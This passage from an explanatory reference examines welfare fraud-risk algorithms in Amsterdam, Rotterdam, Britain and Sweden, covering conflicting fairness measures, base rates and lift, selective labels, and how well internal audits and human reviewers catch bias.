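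- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

The first number in each line depends only on the base rate, and it is 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The differences in the other two numbers almost cancel out. The model was more precise for non-Dutch applicants, which lowered their false positive rate, but it also found a larger share of those who deserved an investigation, which raised it. Nearly all of the 70% gap therefore corresponds to the difference in base rates.

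The developers could not have removed this gap without creating another. If the model had had the same precision and false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants as it did for Dutch applicants, it would have found only 27% of the non-Dutch applicants who deserved an investigation, compared with 44% of the Dutch ones.

The city's chosen measure has a similar limit. If a model wrongly flagged the same share of everyone in each group, then with these base rates it would still flag non-Dutch people who did not deserve an investigation about 1.3 times as often as Dutch people who did not deserve one, because such people make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

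All this assumes the labels are accurate. Base rates of 47% and 60% are far above the 7% of people whom caseworkers normally flagged, so they cannot be the rates among ordinary applicants. If officials had also been more likely to label a non-Dutch application "investigation worthy", the real difference in base rates would be smaller, and so would the conflict between the measures.

The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had accused COMPAS of bias because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Because 51% of black defendants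 and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a label that was equally precise for both groups had to produce unequal error rates of some kind.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- A given score means the same probability in every group.
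- People who have the thing looked for get the same average score in every group.
- People who do not have it also get the same average score in every group.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases. The proof does not depend on the source of the scores, so it applies to caseworkers as much as to a model.

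The proofs rule out perfect equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Even without better accuracy, Amsterdam could have narrowed the gaps in both the referral rate and the false positive rate by flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants. This would have widened the gap in the false discovery rate, which was already worse for Dutch applicants.

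### Reweighting the training records

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each training record counts. Among applicants who deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among applicants who did not deserve an investigation, they did the reverse.

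In an invented example, the training data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 with a Western nationality, 45 of them labelled that way. Overall, 52.5% have the label. If each of the 60 labelled non-Western people counts as 0.875 of a person and each of the other 40 as 1.1875, the two sets count as 52.5 and 47.5 people. Similar adjustments bring the Western group to the same 52.5%. In the adjusted data, nationality no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that act as proxies for it.

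Reweighting does not correct any labels. If an official wrongly marked someone as worth investigating, that label stays in the data but counts for less. The method also assumes that the two groups should look equally risky overall. That makes sense if the recorded difference between them comes from biased investigations, but if the difference is real, the model will learn to understate it.

On the test data, the method made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as expected from the arithmetic. The model also seemed better than caseworkers at choosing applications, with a 20% improvement in accuracy in the city's internal tests.

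The team's reweighting had corrected only the bias linked to nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had argued in a letter to officials that even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. Rotterdam's results give his argument some support, since several modest differences there added up to a large one. But the number of possible combinations of traits soon exceeds the number of applicants, so no one can test a model, or caseworkers, for bias against every such group.

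### The pilot

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Sources disagree about the dates, but all place the pilot between spring and late summer 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city had no applications screened the old way over the same period for comparison.

The bias reversed in the live trial, where the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to send fewer. The chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

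According to a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. These performance claims are hard to reconcile with the journalists' account. If the model flagged more people and was right about roughly the same proportion, it must have wrongly flagged more of them. The journalists' account has more support because they used and published the city's counts of correct and incorrect referrals. Their data have flaws too, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

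It may be fair to call the trial's results on bias "inconclusive". If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten, a 22% difference would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The real counts may have given a clearer result, but a trial of this size could not have shown whether small differences between groups were real, let alone differences within them.

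In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

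### Was a fair model possible?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says Amsterdam followed every piece of advice in the "Responsible AI" playbook, and asks whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. De Zwart considered Smart Check a bad idea from the start because the city was judging people by data about past behaviour. Better pilot results would not have answered this objection, because it is a moral one.

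The mathematics is a weaker reason for giving up. No model could have satisfied every critic, because the fairness measures conflict, but Amsterdam had chosen one measure, and the proofs don't rule out a model that meets it. The reweighted model nearly met it for nationality on the test data. It failed on the same measure in the pilot, so something other than the conflict between measures must have caused the failure.

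The threshold is one likely cause of the extra investigations. Problems were far more common in the training records than among ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people. It might also have improved precision, which falls when problems are rarer, but the city would have had to test that.

A bad threshold explains the reversed bias less easily. The bias may have arisen because the 2023 applicants differed from the people in the historical records, which the weights were designed to balance. The labels may also have contributed. The pilot wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, as caseworkers did in their own decisions. If the officials who checked flagged applications more readily confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch people and men, more of those referrals would have counted as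 correct, whether the model or a caseworker had selected them. The model would then have looked biased against Dutch people and women because of how officials judged the results. No one has tested this explanation, and the reversal could also be due to chance.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. More data would have helped distinguish between these explanations. But the city would have had to keep selecting real applicants for investigation with a model that had so far done no better than caseworkers, and it already had a warning that the burden of investigation was falling unevenly.

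Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* describes a deeper limit of the city's approach, which the computer scientist Hilde Weerts identified in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She argues that a fairness measure can show how large a difference is but not whether it is justified. A developer can also meet a numerical target in many ways that do not serve its purpose. For instance, Amsterdam could have equalised its false positive shares by wrongly investigating more Dutch people, which would have helped nobody. Weerts still thinks careful profiling should be possible in some cases, though it may cost so much that the money would be better spent on preventing fraud.

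Oversight of the project partly worked. The city checked for bias in the live results as well as the test results, found signs of it and stopped after about 1,600 applications. By comparison, Rotterdam used its model for four years and DUO used its profile for eleven. But Amsterdam's reviewers had approved the model before the pilot, and the group that opposed it most clearly had no power to stop it. The public record was also outdated. In September 2025, the Algorithm Register listed Smart Check as out of use but still described it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

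The decision also depended on how much certainty the city required. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The local audit office had just advised the city's executive to discuss with the council how much certainty it should seek, and could achieve, in ruling out bias. The executive accepted this advice on 10 October 2023 in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. It stopped the pilot before that discussion took place.

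Caseworkers would not have met such a standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city returned to a process its own tests had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. A city can reasonably demand more from a new system before paying to replace the old one, but it should still correct the old one. Chen says Amsterdam made no systematic attempt to do so. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

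The city did plan one useful test, a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affected enforcement. Officials proposed it in a letter drafted for the council in 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. If officials judged both kinds of case without knowing how the city had selected them, the results could show whether caseworkers were singling out some groups without good reason. Bias in how officials judged the cases would still need a separate test.

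## Base rates and missing outcomes: how performance figures misled reviewers

When Amsterdam tested its first model, about 60% of the Dutch applicants it flagged deserved an investigation, as did 67% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. These precision figures could have misled a reviewer who took them as a forecast. Precision depends on how common the problem is among the people a model scores, and the problem was far more common in the test data than in caseworkers' ordinary work. Rotterdam and Britain's DWP both said their models were better than random selection, which also means little without a base rate. Many agencies cannot supply a base rate because they record outcomes only for the people they investigate.

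### Why precision falls outside the test data

Let *b* be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. A model correctly flags a share *b* × TPR of everyone it scores and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × FPR, so

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

If the problem is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so even a modest false positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. The table uses Amsterdam's error rates but a lower base rate of 7%.

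| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Base rate in the test data | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Precision in the test data | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Precision at a base rate of 7% | 9.2% | 11.4% |

At the lower rate, 70 out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants would deserve an investigation. The model would flag 41 of those 70 and 408 of the other 930.

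The last row is only an illustration. The 7% is the share of people caseworkers used to flag, not a measured base rate. Caseworkers must have missed some applications that deserved investigation, and they flagged others that did not. The real fall in precision was also probably smaller. In the 2023 pilot, the model was right about as often as caseworkers, far more than one time in ten, so the error rates may have changed too.

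The base rate also changes what a score means. Amsterdam investigated applications that scored above 0.56, which sounds like "more likely than not". Suppose that in training data split evenly between the two labels, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an applicant deserved an investigation. Among ordinary applicants at a base rate of 7%, only 7 deserve one for every 93 who do not, so the same score means odds of about 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. This fits Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the pilot's threshold was too low.

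### "50 percent more accurate" than chance

Rotterdam's fraud model was only 50% more accurate than random selection, according to internal city documents described by Lighthouse Reports. About half the people in its training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. If the city's figure means that investigating flagged recipients was 1.5 times as likely to uncover a violation as investigating recipients at random, the success rate was about 31.5% (1.5 × 21%). Out of 1,000 investigations, about 315 would uncover a violation, compared with 210 under random selection, and the other 685 people would be investigated without any violation being found.

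It is unclear which data the city used to measure the lift. If the data resembled the training set, precision on it was 75%, but the same error rates would give a precision of about 44% among ordinary recipients. In the city's 2017 pilot, about 40% of investigations of high scorers found something. On either of the last two figures, most of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

The journalists also showed outside experts the model's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Random selection gives a diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve ran only slightly above it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her verdict and the city's figure can both describe the same model. With a lift of 1.5 and a base rate of 21%, a model that flags a tenth of recipients catches 15% of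 the incorrect claims and wrongly flags 8.7% of people with correct ones, which puts it just above the diagonal.

Because precision cannot exceed 100%, lift also cannot exceed 1/*b*, where *b* is the base rate. The limit is 2 if half the cases are positive, 4.8 at Rotterdam's 21% and about 28 at the 3.6% found in the random check of Dutch student grants in 2014. Lifts from different agencies are therefore not directly comparable. Lift can even rise while precision falls. In the Amsterdam illustration, the lift for non-Dutch applicants rises from 1.1 to 1.3 as precision drops from 67% to 9%.

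Lift alone also does not show how much a model misses. The share of incorrect claims it catches equals lift multiplied by the referral rate. Each year, Rotterdam investigated about 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients, chosen from the top of the list, so a lift of 1.5 would mean that these investigations caught about 5% of the incorrect claims.

### Britain's figure of 2.9

DWP says its model for screening requests for benefit advances is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at identifying fraudulent requests. The statistical annex to the fairness assessment, DWP's *UC Advances Model*, explains the comparison. Staff check a random sample of requests the model rated low risk. DWP combines these low-risk requests "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. It then divides the share of high-risk requests that staff refused by the share they refused in the combined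 sample.

One natural reading is that half the combined sample is high risk and half is low risk. In that case the figure is impossible. Let *h* be the share of high-risk requests that staff refuse and *l* the share of low-risk ones. The refusal rate in the combined sample is (*h* + *l*)/2, and the ratio is

h / ((h + l)/2) = 2h / (h + l)

This cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if staff refuse no low-risk requests at all.

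"Equal proportions" could instead mean that DWP sampled the same percentage of high-risk requests as of low-risk ones. The sample would then have the same mix as the requests themselves, and the comparison would be sound. Or the analysts may have started with a half-and-half sample and given more weight to the low-risk cases, though the annex describes no such weighting. DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms calls the comparison group both a "randomised control group sample" and a "stratified random sample", which does not settle the question. The National Audit Office repeated the figure of "around three times" in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. It attributed the figure to DWP, but readers could easily assume that the auditor had checked it.

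Even if the lift of 2.9 is right, the model probably catches little of the fraud. It led staff to refuse about 7,000 requests in three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. If staff refuse one in five of the requests it flags, a lift of 2.9 implies that they would refuse 6.9% of all requests if they checked every one. If the model scores about as many requests as DWP pays, 1.4 million a year, they would refuse about 97,000 a year, and the 2,300 refusals the model led to are about 2% of that. If staff refuse only one in ten flagged requests, the share is about 5%.

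Schofield told MPs that DWP had no precise statistics on fraudulent advances because it had no formal programme of random checks. The 2.9 figure is also hard to reconcile with this, since a sample that can support a comparison with random selection can also be used to estimate how many requests staff would refuse overall. DWP may consider the sample too small for that estimate, or a refusal too loose a test of fraud, but either problem would also weaken the 2.9 figure.

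### Outcomes only for the people checked

Selective labels, the lack of outcomes for people nobody checked, also affect other fields. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had long known a similar problem as verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to some patients, such as those who already look ill, they can misjudge how accurate their other tests are. Lenders face the same kind of problem because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

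The invented agency from the start of this reference found 250 incorrect claims among the 1,000 people it referred. But it didn't check the other 9,000 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could have incorrect claims. Its model could therefore be catching anything from 3% to 100% of the incorrect claims. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives ranges for a model's accuracy and fairness when the people who made the selection knew things that are not in the data. Getting single figures requires assuming that selection depended only on recorded facts and chance, and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

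Rotterdam's training data probably failed the first condition. Some investigations began with anonymous tips, and the records may not have contained what the informant knew. Lighthouse Reports points out that this could skew the model even if nobody meant to discriminate. Suppose 60% of investigations prompted by tips and 30% of themed investigations uncover a problem, for men and women alike. If three-quarters of the women in the data were investigated because of tips and three-quarters of the men in themed investigations, the records would show problems for 52.5% of the women and 37.5% of the men. The model would learn to rate women as riskier, although the difference came entirely from how people were selected for investigation.

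### How a model can keep its own mistakes

The problem can grow when an agency retrains a model on the cases the model selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle. A decision-maker publishes a model, the population may change in response, the model scores everyone, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for people above the threshold. If the next version is trained only on these data, its training data includes no outcomes for people below the threshold. The cycle was only partial in Rotterdam, which retrained its model every year on a mixture of random checks, themed investigations and the model's own selections.

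Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest score. Each claim had two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1, and each had a true weight of 1 in predicting fraud. The highest-scoring claim always had the maximum value of both. The insurer could learn only the sum of the two weights from such claims, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fitted the results as well as 1 and 1. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on the wrong weights. The insurer would have had no reason to notice, because its predictions could still be right for the only kind of claim it investigated.

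The researchers then had the insurer pick claims at random, giving claims more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection, and the insurer learned the correct weights. The simulation has two inputs, and the researchers have not proved that this remedy always works. A real agency also runs out of identical files at the top of its list and has to check more varied ones. But the simulation shows why high precision is poor evidence that a model is right about people it never selects.

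The claimants against SyRI warned that extra checks could produce extra findings, which would then lead to more checks. This can happen when a system learns from the number of problems recorded in each place, as some policing systems do. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore and found that unequal treatment grew in most scenarios, though the growth could subside when the pattern of reported crime shifted, and then intensify again.

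A benefit model usually learns from the share of investigations that find something, so checking a group more often does not by itself make the group look riskier. Investigations that find nothing can correct an overestimate of a group's risk at the next retraining, but an underestimate can last for years because investigators rarely check that group. None of the audits of welfare models measured a feedback loop directly, so it is unknown how much such loops contributed to the disparities.

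### What a control sample corrects, and its price

A control sample lets the agency estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose the invented agency also checks 300 of the 9,000 people it did not refer, chosen at random, and finds 25 incorrect claims. Each person checked represents 30 people, so the agency estimates that it missed 750 incorrect claims. Adding the 250 it already knew about brings the total to 1,000, which means the base rate is 10% and the model catches 25% of incorrect claims. The estimate is rough, because chance alone could plausibly put the number of missed claims anywhere from about 470 to 1,030.

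Without the weights, an agency that pooled its 1,300 checks would find 275 incorrect claims and put the base rate at 21%, twice the true figure. Rotterdam's training data had a similar excess. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores determine which cases people audit, estimates that ignore this can stay wrong however many cases they audit. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the example, corrects the error. The same weighting would make a half-and-half sample, like the one DWP may have used, suitable for calculating lift.

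The sample must also be random and recent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) offers a guarantee on the error rate of automated fraud decisions only if every case has the same chance of an audit and the error rate does not drift too far over the period. The guarantee fails if staff choose which cases to audit.

In Sweden, random checks showed that a model could find only a small share of the people who made mistakes in their benefit applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, 20.2% of randomly sampled applications for temporary parental benefit contained at least one wrongly paid day. If that rate applied to the 977,730 people who applied in 2017, about 197,500 of them made a mistake. The model selected 5,082 people, so even if it had been right every time, it could have found at most 2.6% of them. If the agency was looking for the most serious cases, which would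 be reasonable, it should have measured how many of those the model found.

The main objection to random checks is that they waste investigators' time. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, puts a number on the loss. Making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected score per decision by about half a percent, though the simulation did not measure the effect on cash recovered. Benefit agencies would probably lose more. If an agency moves a share *e* of its checks from the model's list to random selection, and the list has a lift of *L*, the number of incorrect claims it finds falls by

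e × (1 − 1/L)

With 8% of checks made at random, the loss is 2.7% for a lift of 1.5 and 5.2% for a lift of 2.9. It cannot exceed 8%. The formula assumes the agency drops average checks from its list. If it drops the lowest-scoring ones instead, the loss should be smaller.

Random checks also burden the people checked. In the invented example, 275 of the 300 people in the control sample had done nothing wrong. Checking documents rather than someone's home would be cheaper and less intrusive but would miss some problems. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) models this choice over two rounds of decisions. Rough checks cost less in the first round, but accurate ones brought the second-round threshold closer to the best one. An agency that does no random checks still burdens people, because every year it investigates them using a model whose errors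 it cannot measure.

### When a definition sets the base rate

Someone has to define fraud before a random sample can show how common it is. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year in temporary parental benefit, including 800 million kronor that parents obtain by deliberate fraud. These estimates helped justify new powers for the agency.

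Caseworkers recorded the days the agency had paid wrongly in a random sample of applications, but did not establish whether the errors were deliberate. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. Lighthouse Reports found that this rule classifies nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraudulent. Without any change in parents' behaviour, requiring four wrong days would cut that share to just over 6%, and would cut fraud as a share of all applications from almost 5% to a little over 1%.

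The two-day rule also helps explain why fraud accounts for so much of the money, about 62% of the total. Applications with more wrong days tend to cost more, so the rule puts many of the most expensive mistakes in the fraud category. Some parents who claim several wrong days are surely cheating, but others may have misunderstood a rule and repeated the same mistake all week.

Criminal cases give a much lower count. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 of them to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These numbers understate fraud, because a conviction requires strong proof and the agency investigates only a small fraction of applications, but they do not support the two-day rule. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two days, again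 citing the risk of helping fraudsters, although it had applied the rule to a random sample to produce a statistic.

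## Why internal review did not stop these systems

Missing outcome data help explain why agencies overrated their models, but not why reviewers accepted differences between groups. In five of the eight cases so far, someone compared groups and found differences while the agency was still using or developing the model. Many cases involve more than one type of failure.

| System | Main failure | Second problem |
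|---|---|---|
| SyRI | No known test for differences between groups | No independent check before a project began |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No known test for differences between groups | False answers to the regulator |
| Rotterdam | Disparity found, model kept in use | Ready-made test left unused |
| Dutch student grants | Data on origin missing | The one check could hardly fail |
| Sweden | Inspectorate's warning overruled | The agency's own test could hardly fail |
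| France | Disparity found and judged acceptable | Comparison presented only after a lawsuit |
| United Kingdom | Disparity found and judged acceptable | Data missing for most protected characteristics |
| Amsterdam | Welfare recipients' objections overruled | Bias returned in the live trial, and the city then stopped |

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* attributes poor oversight to limited enforcement capabilities and a lack of awareness. That explanation fits the agencies that never looked for disparities, but not those that found one and kept using the system. The agencies in Sweden and Britain had set numerical limits, but nobody had to stop or change a model that exceeded them. In Amsterdam, the developers knew that uncorrected bias would end the project. This may be why the city stopped, though it is also easier to end a pilot than a system that staff already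 depend on.

Reviewers also tended to check a model's inputs, which they can do by reading a list. Rotterdam's auditors and Britain's IMA were both reassured that the models did not use nationality as an input, although the disparities appeared in whom the models selected.

Other reviews came too late to question the model's purpose. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. CNAF's ethics committee first met after the agency had largely settled on targeted checks.

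### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) looked at internal controls beyond these cases in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The auditors chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to be used badly. They assessed governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethical principles in all four areas.

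The auditors used documents and interviews to judge whether each control was effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control left a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any key element.

Three of the nine algorithms passed, and all three were technically simple. One matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines, one helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and one sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments.

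Three of the six failures were mainly about IT management rather than fairness. The agencies using algorithms for rent benefit, state pensions and coronavirus support for businesses could not show that only the right staff could access the data or change the algorithms. The other three failures were a police system for predicting crime, a search tool for migrants' records and software that assesses identity photos. These had several weaknesses, including a lack of checks for bias.

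In most cases, nobody had checked whether the algorithm disadvantaged particular groups, and the organisations did not routinely have the expertise to do so. The auditors could establish that these checks were missing, but not whether the algorithms were biased. The agency responsible for identity photos had outsourced its software and did not know which variables the software used. The agency could still, in principle, have compared how often the software rejected photos of people from different groups.

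The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries whether they could responsibly keep using the six algorithms. Information and privacy officers within government assessed the risks and satisfied her that they were under control for the time being. She told the auditors this a week before they published their report. The government had again relied on internal reviewers, this time to decide whether failures in internal control mattered. Continuing may still have been the right decision, since switching off the pension or rent benefit software could have delayed payments to people entitled to them.

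Some of the organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

The auditors have since examined three algorithms a year, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). One of the latest is iTrechter, a police profiling system. The auditors told parliament in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police had reduced the risk of direct discrimination by giving objective grounds for the characteristics they used. But the police had done nothing to reduce the risk of indirect discrimination and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment.

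For about half of the iTrechter profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. A public prosecutor reviews the reasons for the profiles, which gives some outside control, but the reasons do not show whom the profiles select. In 2022 the auditors had also found no bias checks and no impact assessment for the police's crime prediction system.

### Do officials correct wrong referrals?

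Agencies often defend a model by saying that a person always makes the decision. The Dutch government said this about a police model that estimates whether young people will reoffend (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The defence combines two claims: that officials correct the model's wrong referrals, and that an investigation does no harm in itself.

A common objection to the first claim is that people show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, but experiments support this less than one might expect. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on risk scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared people's responses to the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no evidence of automation bias.

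In one experiment, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the study's next experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of child protection workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that officials would remove the child from home within two years. The researchers transcribed discussions of 207 reports and found only two cases in which workers changed their decision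 because of a high score. Workers mostly ignored middling scores. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often explained it away, for example by saying that the model relied too much on the family's past.

Only some of the 207 discussions involved a score, so two changes are a somewhat larger share of those discussions than 2 out of 207. Even so, these workers were clearly not following the model mechanically. But officials can ignore a score that is right as well as one that is wrong, so ignoring scores is not the same as correcting them.

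*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used a randomised trial to measure whether a similar child protection score improved officials' decisions. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, teams could consult the score for some reported families but not for others, and the researchers then checked hospital records. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. When teams could see the score, they also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no detectable increase in harm. This result is less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

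Grimon and Mills estimate that workers given the algorithm's score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because no cases in the trial were decided by the algorithm alone. The trial is still strong evidence that human review can add something useful.

The child protection evidence is weaker when applied to fraud checks. The child protection teams discussed reports regardless of score, and they knew about the caller's current allegation, which the model did not use. Officials who work down a fraud list mostly see people the model has already flagged, and may have little information about them that the model did not use.

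Human reviewers can also pass on a model's bias even when they do not follow its advice closely. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they were using.

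Participants followed the generic and fair models equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed whom they chose. Participants without advice favoured women, while those advised by the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

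Participants earned more when the person they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either model. They therefore had a financial reason to accept biased advice. Officials whose managers judge them by how many incorrect claims they find may face a similar incentive.

A model whose advice people rarely follow can still have a noticeable effect if that advice always favors the same group. Suppose reviewers ignore the advice in nine decisions out of ten and choose men and women equally often in those cases. If they follow advice to choose the man in the tenth, they will choose men 55% of the time.

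Reviewers can correct many errors and still leave the disparity unchanged. Suppose a model wrongly refers 100 of every 1,000 Dutch-born recipients and 200 of every 1,000 migrants. If officials drop half of each group's wrong referrals before investigating, 50 Dutch-born recipients and 100 migrants remain, so migrants are still twice as likely to be investigated wrongly. To close the gap, officials would have to drop three-quarters of the migrants' wrong referrals. At DUO, officials' choices widened the gap.

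TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025) lists several wrong assumptions about reviewers, including that they know what to do and are able to do it. For instance, the caseworkers who checked childcare benefit applications could not see which indicators had raised a score, so they could not tell when nationality had contributed to it.

### Is an investigation harmless?

None of these experiments tests the claim that an investigation is harmless to someone who did nothing wrong. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency relied on that claim when it said a wrongful selection was not a disadvantage, and so did CNAF when it described a check as simply a request for answers.

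Officials often correct a wrong referral by investigating it, but this kind of review fully protects people only if the investigation itself does not harm them.

The burden of being flagged varies widely between systems, and it was relatively light in the Dutch scheme for coronavirus support. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the algorithm approved low-risk applications without involving an official, and businesses received the money within five days. High-risk applications had to wait for an official, and a business that had once misused the scheme faced a manual check every time it applied again.

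Grimon and Mills count unnecessary investigations of Black families as a harm, even though human teams made every decision to investigate. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more generally that auditors should treat the burdens of investigation, delay and appeal as part of a system's performance. An agency could record how long it delayed payments to people it later cleared, and how often it visited their homes or suspended their benefits, then compare groups. If the burdens were small and evenly spread, the agency would have a much better case that its wrong referrals did little harm.

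### When agencies stopped a model themselves

Amsterdam and Rotterdam stopped their models partly because their own staff had found signs of bias. Both cities also faced outside criticism, so it is hard to tell whether the internal findings would have been enough on their own.

The tax authority stopped using its childcare benefits model in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection requirements, including an adequate description of the privacy risks. The data protection regulator published its finding of discrimination the same month, so internal review alone is unlikely to explain the decision.

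Stopping a model does not remove bias from the choice of whom to check. Amsterdam's caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the city's first model. The Algemene Rekenkamer also cites an investigation by the consultancy PwC, which found messages within the tax authority in which staff judged fraud risk by nationality and appearance.

Random selection avoids this problem only if the agency draws from everyone who receives the benefit. Even then, officials can judge some groups' cases more harshly than others'.

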